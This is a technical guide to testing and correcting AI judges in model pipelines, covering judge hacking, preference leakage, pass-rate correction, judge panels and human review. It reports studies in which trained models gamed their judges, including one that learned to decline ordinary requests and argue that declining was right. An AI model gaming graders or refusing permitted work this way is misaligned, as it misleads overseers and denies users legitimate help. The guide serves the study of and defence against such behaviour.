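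Training the reward model on more comparisons improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest true score that selection could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. The paper also found that true scores often don't follow a normal distribution, especially at the extremes, where the best of many drafts falls. The figures of 0.73 and 1.25 therefore illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't serve as forecasts for a real pipeline.

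### Repeated revision

A judge's scores can diverge from quality even when no model is being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay against a rubric and wrote comments, and another copy revised it. Each essay had three human readers with a background in the humanities, who scored every version without knowing which round it came from.

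With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores started close to the human scores, but it then rated the revisions much higher than people did. By the last round, the human scores were falling. Only grammar and punctuation improved steadily according to both the judge and the readers. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the essays improved in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. Another of their results fits that explanation poorly. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier rounds gave the essays scores that stayed close to the human ones. If the model simply couldn't detect the faults, the fresh copy would have missed them too. The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the gap between the judge's scores and the readers'. When the writer and the judge saw different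 numbers of earlier rounds, that gap was no longer statistically significant, although with 23 essays per setting a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

These results come from old models and one subjective task. But a builder can repeat the check with one extra call, by giving the final version to a fresh copy of the judge and comparing the two scores.

Software that tunes prompts can run into the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that kept rewriting a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser added a standard opening full of those words to every explanation. This raised the scores without adding any new information to the explanations.

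Adjusting the judge can go wrong in the same way. The developers tuned that judge's prompt on a small subset of their data until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set, agreement was 51.9%, because the tuning had selected a prompt that suited the subset.

### Training workers on accepted answers

Suppose the workers in the invented set learn from their own accepted answers. As before, the judge accepts 760 of the 800 right answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones. Of those 120, 90 come from the 100 wrong answers that look plausible. The accepted set is 86% right, up from 80% before judging, but the share of plausible errors also rises slightly, from 10% to 10.2%.

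If each new worker reproduces the mix of answers it learned from, accuracy after three rounds reaches 90%, while the judge accepts 94% of the answers. So training on a biased judge's choices can help, but it can't teach the worker to avoid errors that the judge accepts almost as readily as right answers. After those three rounds, 96% of the remaining errors are plausible ones, so the judge rejects few of them.

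Real training can produce worse results than this, because the worker can also learn new ways to raise the judge's score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The reward was a judge's confidence that the solution was right, and the judge saw the problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results on 200 problems outside the training set, before and after 150 training steps.

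| Judge | Worker | Judge accepts | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

When Wang rewarded the 1.5B worker for matching the answer key, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that worker was capable of improving. The 0.5B worker showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat results are weaker evidence about the judges.

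The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the worker adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step is correct, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

A judge's error rate measured before training can be badly out of date afterwards. With its threshold fixed at the start, the 7B judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B worker's wrong answers before training and 47% in the last third of training. For the 1.5B judge, that share rose from 45% to 99%. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the worker in the end (rank correlation −0.69). Size was a poorer guide, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely.

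The accuracy of training samples was also misleading. For the 0.5B worker under the 7B judge, it rose from 23% to 47%. In the runs Wang checked, most of this kind of rise came from the worker varying its answers less, which brought its samples closer to the answers it already gave at temperature 0. A builder should compare accuracy before and after training at the same temperature and on problems the worker hasn't trained on.

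### When the outside judge is fooled as well

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then trained workers against those judges.

When judges gave a score without reasoning first, most workers reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same work eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each request didn't prevent it either.

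With judges that reasoned before scoring, one worker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to decline ordinary requests and add text arguing that declining was the right response. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising too, but gpt-oss-120b was also rewarding the refusals. Rewriting its prompt several times, with rules aimed at this trick, didn't stop it from giving them high scores.

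The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the worker's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Two strong graders can therefore approve work that a person would quickly reject. Both graders come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether the trick would work on a grader from another company.

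The link between the training judges and gpt-oss-120b may also have mattered. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left that reasoning out of the judges' training, the workers no longer scored well when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test did not predict how training would turn out. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with it slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86), yet the two led to opposite results.

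### Judging workers that learned from the judge

Weaker models are often trained on a stronger model's answers, and the same strong model may later judge their work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of two small models, giving each copy 30,000 answers from one of three teacher models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The teachers then compared the trained copies' answers.

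For each student, let W_own be its win rate when its own teacher judges and W_other its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students in a comparison, of

(W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other)

When the students of GPT-4o and Gemini were both versions of Mistral 7B, they had a score of 23.6%. If the two students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

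| Link between the teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The last row may make a distantly related model look safer than it is, because the judges in that row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker judges give noisier verdicts, which pull both win rates towards 50% and lower the score.

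The score also fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's choices between existing answers instead of from answers the teacher wrote. That gives builders some reason to prefer this method if the same strong model will train the workers and later judge them. But the score only measures how far two judges disagree about each other's students, and human raters would have to settle which judge is right. Telling the judge about the problem didn't reduce its bias, but estimating the bias on a separate set with human labels and correcting for it cut one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

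### A planner that approves its own misreading

Suppose a company's financial year starts in April and somebody asks for revenue by financial quarter. The planner assumes the year starts in January and tells five workers which months to add up. Each worker adds them correctly. The judge, which is the same model as the planner, checks the totals against the plan and accepts all five.

Nothing inside the pipeline reveals the mistake. The workers agree because they followed the same instructions, and better drafts, or more of them, would contain the same mistake. Revision might make the results worse, because the judge would send back any draft that used the right months.

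A planted fault can show how far the judge relies on the plan:

1. **Prepare the plans.** Take tasks with known answers and correct plans, and change one requirement in half of the plans.
2. **Collect the work.** Run the workers until there are 100 pieces of work that followed a faulty plan and 100 correct pieces that followed a sound one.
3. **Judge everything twice.** In one fresh call the judge sees the original task and the plan. In another it sees only the original task.
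4. **Compare the verdicts piece by piece.** Count wrongly accepted work and wrongly rejected work separately.

The results might look like this:

| What the judge sees | Faulty work accepted | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Task and plan | 70 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Task only | 25 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

If 50 of the faulty pieces got through only when the judge saw the plan, and 5 only when it didn't, the difference is 45 pieces with a standard error of about 7. In this hypothetical case, seeing the plan clearly makes the judge accept more faulty work. But the plan also contains useful information, such as which part of the job a worker was supposed to do, and without it the judge rejects more sound work. Two calls can combine the advantages, with one checking the final result against the original task and the other checking each part against the plan.

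The planted fault makes the task-only judge look better than it will be in practice, because someone else inserted the fault and the judge has no particular tendency to read the task that way. When the planner misreads an ambiguous sentence on its own, the same model may well misread it again as judge, even in a fresh context. The builder should repeat the test with real misreadings from the logs and add a judge from another model family. If only that judge catches them, hiding the plan isn't enough to stop the planner's model from repeating its own misreadings as judge.

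### Loss of variety and the monoculture argument

A small leaning can also make the accepted work more alike. Suppose workers write half their answers in a plain style and half in a formal one, and the two are equally good. The judge picks the formal answer in 60% of the pairs that contain one of each. If the next worker learns from the winners and reproduces their mix, the share p of formal answers changes each round to

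p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

It rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. The increase in any single round is too small to look alarming. Two extreme forms of the same effect are the standard opening that the prompt optimiser added to every explanation and the one argument that Liu and colleagues' worker gave for declining every request.

Average scores won't show whether the outputs have become less varied. To check, a builder can sample 50 accepted outputs from an early round and 50 from a late one, and ask a person to count the different approaches or openings in each set. A loss of variety may not matter for code that only has to pass its tests, but it removes much of what the customer is paying for when a pipeline proposes research ideas or advertisements.

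The wider worry is that many organisations will use the same judge. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that hire from the same group of candidates. They showed that the firms can make worse hires overall when both use one ranking algorithm than when each evaluates candidates itself, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm. The firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same flawed list, whereas its own evaluation might have found someone the first firm missed.

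A single consistent standard also has advantages, because equal work gets equal treatment, people can learn what is required, and somebody can measure the standard's bias and correct it once for everyone. Using different standards also gives bad work more chances to pass. Suppose three departments review the same reports, and all use the invented judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If its verdicts are steady, 5% of the sound reports fail in every department and 60% of the faulty ones pass. If the departments instead use three equally accurate judges whose errors are unrelated, only about one sound report in 8,000 fails everywhere, but about 94% of the faulty reports pass in at least one department. Variety is therefore worth more where the main danger is missing something good, as in hiring or research, than where a single accepted error can do serious harm.

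### A published figure from one family of graders

Figures that a company publishes can also depend on one grader. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

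A slight bias in the rater is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The exact level is less certain. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so about 64% falls somewhere between "collaborates" and "leads". If the rater moved one in ten of those cases up to AL4, the figure would rise by about six points. Anthropic could check the trend by having people and another company's model rate a sample from both months without knowing which month each task came from.

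Some outside checking has begun. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from other organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. In November, the research group METR published a review, based on internal data and staff interviews, which concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding concerns the speed of development rather than the share of work that Claude leads, so it makes a large role for Claude more believable but doesn't confirm the 26%. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this would make the work harder to check.

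### Plotting the judge against a held-out grader

A held-out grader is a test, a person or another model whose verdicts never guide the pipeline. Scoring the same outputs with it after every round shows whether the judge's rising scores reflect better work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B as a held-out grader for workers trained against other judges. However, one of those judges was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and models from the same family may share biases.

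In the simple model from the start of this section, the judge's score rises by 1.46 with four drafts, and 0.73 of that is bias. A held-out grader with unrelated biases would measure a gain of 0.73, so the gap between the two gains would equal the judge's full bias. If the two graders' biases had a correlation of 0.5, the held-out grader would measure a gain of 1.09, and the gap would be only half the bias. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but two scores that rise together are weak evidence of quality unless the held-out grader is a test or a person.

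The two graders will usually disagree at the start, so the useful measure is the change since then. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts outputs that are wrong according to the known answers but that the judge accepts. It records exploitation of a loophole only when that share has risen by at least five points over its starting value at two evaluations in a row. Applied to all the wrong answers in the invented set of 1,000 tasks, the rule might work like this:

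| Round | Judge accepts | Actually right | Wrong but accepted | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 800 | 120 | – |
| 1 | 905 | 820 | 125 | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 925 | 830 | 135 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 950 | 820 | 172 | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 970 | 800 | 195 | 7.5 points |

The judge's acceptance rate improves in every round, but the known answers show that the work was best after round 2 and began to decline in round 3, so the builder should go back to the round 2 version. With only 200 tasks, each share of wrong but accepted answers would have a standard error of more than two points, so a five-point rise could be partly luck.

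Once a company has used the known answers to choose which round to keep, they no longer count as held out. The company should report accuracy on a third set of tasks that nobody used to make that choice. Somebody should also read about 20 outputs from each round. Reading them would have exposed Liu and colleagues' worker, which two strong model judges had approved.

### Swapping the judge

When a builder uses a judge's verdicts to decide which worker to keep, a second judge can show whether the choice depends on the first judge. Both judges should compare the workers' first drafts, because the first judge has already selected and revised the later versions and may have favoured one worker in doing so.

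Suppose two workers, X and Y, each attempt the same 400 tasks. The usual judge prefers X's draft on 224 of them (56%), and a judge from another model family prefers it on 184 (46%). On 70 tasks only the usual judge prefers X, and on 30 only the second judge does. The difference of 40 tasks has a standard error of 10, so the two judges do differ. It is less clear whether the second judge would prefer Y on a larger sample, because 184 is only 1.6 standard errors below half of 400.

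The swap shows that the ranking depends on the judge, but not which ranking is right. People can settle much of that question by checking the 100 tasks on which the judges disagree. If worker X was trained on the usual judge's answers, preference leakage is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement.

A ranking that stays the same after the swap may still be biased, because the second judge may share the first one's preferences. In Li and colleagues' results, the leakage score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a builder who swapped one of those judges for the other would have seen almost no change. Yet both pairings with Gemini produced scores of 16% to 28%. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama preferred similar answers. At least one replacement judge should therefore have a record of disagreeing with the usual judge on earlier work. Human raters can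 fill this role when no such model is available.

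## Adding checks that do not depend on the one grader

A check from outside the pipeline is more useful the less its mistakes overlap with the judge's. Automated tests are usually the most independent, followed by human labels, a judge from another developer, and a panel of judges.

To compare them, suppose the judge in the invented set of 1,000 tasks is somewhat better than the one in earlier sections. It still accepts 95% of the 800 right answers, but it now rejects 60% of the 200 wrong ones instead of 40%. It accepts 760 right answers and 80 wrong ones, giving a pass rate of 84% when the true figure is 80%. The 80 wrong answers that go out and the inflated pass rate are separate problems for the builder, and they need different remedies.

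### Tests and answer keys

Running round(2.5) returns 2, whatever the worker wrote or the judge accepted. Software can also check parts of written work, such as whether each quotation appears on the page it cites or whether the figures in a table add up to the stated total. Tests take time to write but almost no computing to run, so they can be run on every answer before it goes to the judge. If tests caught half of the 80 wrong answers, 95% of the accepted work would be right, up from 90.5%.

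Someone who has read the original request but not the plan should set the expected results for each test. In the earlier example of a financial year that starts in April, a test written by the planner would expect totals for calendar quarters and fail any worker who used the right months. Workers also shouldn't see all the tests, or they may write code that handles only those cases.

Tests miss whatever their author didn't think of. The game maker described earlier could have passed tests of every feature and still confused its users.

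An answer key exists only for tasks that somebody has already solved, but a builder can mix a few of those into live work. Twenty solved tasks in every batch of 1,000 would give 200 checks of the judge after ten batches. The solved tasks have to resemble the live ones, and somebody should check that the key is right when the judge's verdict differs from it.

### Why a judge needs labels from people

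People can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a brief answers the question or a reply is tactful. Their labels also reveal errors that a model judge repeats every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the human average and were 23 points higher on average. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. Both model judges were old and the answers came from GPT-2, so current judges should do better.

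Norman and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and accuracy in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally repeatable on MT-Bench (0.977 and 0.988). On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, their kappas were 0.84 and 0.58.

Public benchmarks can help a builder shortlist judges, but they don't agree on which is best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Part of the reason is that all the kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of one another, so tiny differences change the order. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. (The gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, mentioned at the start, is probably not all due to chance agreement. The raw figure left out ties,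 and kappa seems to have included them.)

### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). The judge then reports a pass rate of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the invented judge, the formula gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

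The first formula also shows that an imperfect judge shrinks differences in accuracy. If the workers' true accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the reported rate would rise only from 84% to 89.5%. This judge overstates accuracy when the true rate is below about 89% and understates it above that.

The correction doesn't improve the output. The 80 wrong answers are still among the 840 accepted ones, and nobody knows which they are.

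### What a small sample can establish

In practice the builder has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from labelled answers. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 tasks, drawn at random, and find 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of answers judged, m₀ the number of labelled wrong answers and m₁ the number of labelled right ones. With these figures, the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 8.5 points. The main weakness is that 40 wrong answers fix q₀ only to within 15 points, and dividing by 0.55 then nearly doubles every error.

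The builder could have ignored the judge and counted the right answers among the 200 labels. That gives plus or minus 5.5 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise here. Lee and colleagues show that the correction beats labels alone only for some combinations of judge quality and true accuracy. A judge that accepted 97% of right answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 3.9 points.

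There is a better way to use the same 200 labels with the weaker judge. The builder works out what share of the accepted answers is right and what share of the rejected ones is, and weights the two by how often the judge accepts and rejects:

0.84 × 90.5% + 0.16 × 25% = 80%

The interval is then about 4.7 points either way. This is the estimate to report for a pipeline whose labels come from its current work.

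The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the builder changes the workers and has no labels for the new ones yet. The shares of 90.5% and 25% depend on how often the workers are right, so they go out of date when that changes, but the judge's q₁ and q₀ may still hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states the condition that the judge must have the same error rates on the new model's answers.

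That condition can easily fail. Suppose the new workers are also right 80% of the time, but their mistakes are more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them. The pass rate is then 88%, and the old correction gives 87% instead of the true 80%. Wang's training runs, described earlier, show that this can happen.

Published corrections for a judge's errors sometimes assume that error rates measured on one type of comparison also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, a type missing from the labelled set. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

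Comparing two systems takes even more labels, because both corrected rates are uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a correction based on 48 labels per condition cut the difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. With another rater's labels, the corrected difference was 7.0 points. The paper concludes that 48 labels per condition are too few for a precise corrected figure.

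More labels cannot fix a judge that hardly separates right from wrong, because q₁ + q₀ − 1 is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates are greatly magnified. A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one in live use that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with customers. If such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could be almost anything.

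### When people disagree

People can reasonably disagree about much of what a judge grades, so a label isn't always simply right or wrong. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is helpful because one values brevity and the other wants detail. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and argue that forcing each rater to pick one answer distorts the comparison between the raters and the judge.

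A form that allows only one answer can make a judge seem to disagree with human raters even when they all read a reply the same way. If they all think the reply could fairly pass or fail, the raters may tend to choose "fail" and the judge "pass". Another judge might match the raters' choices on such replies but be worse on the clear ones. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced choices could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their own method selected.

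Their remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. On a pass-or-fail question, this means adding an "either" option. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used simulations to compare this with collecting more ratings. In the simulations, the judges selected using one rating per item with the extra option were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without it. Real raters may be less consistent than simulated ones, but the option is easy to add.

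The reported result should also include the answers marked "either". If people mark 150 of 200 answers as right, 30 as wrong and 20 as "either", the true pass rate for that sample is between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of the "either" answers the standard accepts. More labels won't narrow this range, so the builder has to decide what the pipeline should accept and put it in the rubric.

### A judge from another developer

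A second judge model can check every answer, which people can rarely do. If it comes from another company, it won't favour the strong model's writing as its own, and it may interpret an ambiguous request differently. But it won't reliably catch mistakes that models from different companies share.

Adding a check needn't be expensive. In April 2026, when Norman and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and had a kappa of 0.31 on JudgeBench, while the open model gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15 and reached 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.88, and cost $5.

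Suppose the second judge in the invented example has the same rates as the first, accepting 95% of right answers and rejecting 60% of wrong ones. The result depends on how far the two judges' mistakes coincide and on what the software does when they disagree:

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 760 | 80 | 0 |
| Both must accept, unrelated errors | 722 | 32 | 0 |
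| Both must accept, error correlation 0.5 | 741 | 56 | 0 |
| People settle the splits, error correlation 0.5 | 779 | 56 | 86 |

If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the second would reject 48 of the 80 wrong answers that the first accepts, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would reject only 24.

### Panels and effective votes

Adding more judges has the same limit. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a jury of smaller ones, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites their work as evidence that a jury of models from different companies can reduce bias. A jury helps less when its members' errors are more strongly correlated.

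Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance v, and each pair has a correlation of c. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Independent judges would have v / n. A panel is therefore worth as many independent judges as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7. The table shows how quickly extra judges stop helping.

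| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.39 between judges, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Each judge still costs a full call, so replacing one with a less similar judge is usually a better use of money than adding a tenth judge.

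The correlation c has to be between the judges' errors, so measuring it requires known answers. Good judges agree on most verdicts because they are right, and using that agreement as c would make a good panel look useless. The formula also does not account for a bias that all the judges share, such as leniency, which averaging their verdicts does not remove.

Even when judges make unrelated errors, a majority vote may accept almost as much bad work as a single judge. If three judges each accept a wrong answer 40% of the time, the majority accepts it 35% of the time, so 70 of 200 wrong answers get through instead of 80. The same vote raises the number of right answers accepted from 760 to about 794.

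### Chained judges

Some pipelines save money with a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is right on some cases that the expensive one would get wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026, revised October) tested whether that happens. Its cheap judges were two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. The more expensive judges were three language models from the lower-priced ranges of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

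The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, but in the main comparisons each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27.

The two kinds of judge also made the same mistakes. The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and checked how the three language models had judged the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 96% matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 Jev cases that had several raters.

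Chains added little accuracy. With the lower-priced language models as the second stage, the best chain beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with a confidence threshold chosen on the same data. Juries of the judges did no better than their most accurate member. On most of the test sets, though, chains matched the best language model for less than half its cost. A builder should treat a chain as a way to save money unless tests on the pipeline's own work show that the second judge corrects the first.

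Having a model review its own verdict is even less promising. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, gave six models their own verdicts and explanations and asked them to correct any mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate, with a small drop for GPT-4o and larger drops for small open models. These are older models, and one person supplied all the labels, but the result fits the evidence that critics copy mistakes from reasoning they are shown. It is therefore better to show a second judge the work without the first verdict.

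### Sending disagreements to people

When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so a split is a sensible reason to ask a person. In the last row of the table comparing two judges, people review 86 answers out of 1,000. They find 48 wrong ones and save 38 right ones from rejection. The table assumes that people always decide correctly. Reviewers should reach their own view before they see either verdict, for the same reason that a second judge should.

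The weak point is the 56 wrong answers that nobody checks because both judges accepted them. They make up 7% of the 797 answers that both judges accepted. Confidence is no better a guide, because the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

People therefore need to check some of the answers both judges accept. A random 5% of these would be about 40 answers, about three of them wrong. Checking them would remove few of the errors in the output, but over several batches it would give an estimate of how many wrong answers both judges accept. If people repeatedly find the same kind of mistake, the builder can write a test for it.

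### What disagreement can prove without labels

Two judges' verdicts can prove that at least one of them is below a stated standard, even when nobody knows the right answers or labelling them would cost too much. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that tries every possible number of right answers and checks whether all the judges could have met the standard. The alarm goes off if they could not have met it for any of those numbers.

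Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers. Judge A accepts 90 and judge B accepts 50. The builder requires each judge to accept at least 80% of the right answers and reject at least 80% of the wrong ones. Let Q be the unknown number of right answers.

- Judge A can accept at most all Q right answers and 20% of the others. To reach 90, Q must be at least 87.5.
- Judge B must accept at least 80% of the right answers. Having accepted only 50, it can meet the standard only if Q is at most 62.5.

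No value of Q satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge fails. The proof needs no labels and no assumption that the judges' errors are unrelated.

The alarm doesn't show which judge failed. If Q is 90, the problem is judge B, and if it is 50, the problem is judge A. The alarm also doesn't go off when the judges agree, even if both are wrong. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, so with ambiguous work the question may be at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel's only demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and a group of researchers could not both have been more than 50% correct on every type of verdict. The method suits a pipeline that already runs two judges, because the check costs nothing extra and can show that it's time to pay for labels.

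### A minimum test plan

How much testing is worthwhile depends on what happens when a wrong answer gets through. The table gives a starting point for two invented pipelines, one that drafts summaries for colleagues to read and correct, and another that prepares payments.

| Step | Low stakes: internal summaries | High stakes: payments |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | On every answer | On every answer, with expected results set by someone who hasn't seen the plan |
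| Known answers | 200 random tasks | Random tasks until they include 200 wrong answers |
| People per answer | One, with an "either" option | Three working separately, with an "either" option |
| Stability | 100 tasks judged three times | The same, plus tasks chosen because they are hard |
| Second judge | On the labelled tasks only | On every answer, from another developer |
| Regular human review | 20 accepted answers a month | All splits, 5% of agreements and every payment above a set amount |

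If a judge compares answers, both pipelines should also swap the order of the answers. The high-stakes pipeline also needs the tests for self-preference and shared errors from the earlier sections.

At five minutes an answer, labelling 200 tasks takes one person about 17 hours. If the payment workers are wrong 20% of the time, finding 200 wrong answers means labelling about 1,000 tasks, which takes 250 hours in total with three people on each. This larger sample lets the builder estimate the judge's specificity to within about 7 percentage points instead of 15. Labelling mainly the answers that the judge rejected would save time, but it would make the judge look better at catching errors than it is.

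The results should include all four counts as well as a summary. The invented judge agrees with the known answers on 88% of tasks and has a kappa of 0.59, but neither figure shows what the person responsible for the payments needs to know, that it accepts 40% of wrong answers. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order, repeating each verdict at least three times and using two different kinds of benchmark. Their protocol is a good way to screen candidate judges before anyone pays for labels.

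Somebody should write down the acceptable error rate before seeing the results. For the payments, the standard might be that people find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen accepted answers. Meeting it would show only that the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. If one bad payment in 100 would be too many, a person has to approve each payment, and the judge can only help decide which ones to examine most closely.

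### When to run the tests again

Four events call for a new run:

- a new version of any model in the pipeline, including the workers'
- a change to the judge's prompt or rubric
- a change of effort level, including a new default
- a new kind of task

After changing the judge, the builder can reuse the labelled tasks and compare the old and new verdicts on each one. Suppose that, of 200 tasks, the new judge gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss of 10 has a standard error of about 4.5, so the change has probably made the judge worse. The builder should keep the old version while somebody reads the 15 new errors.

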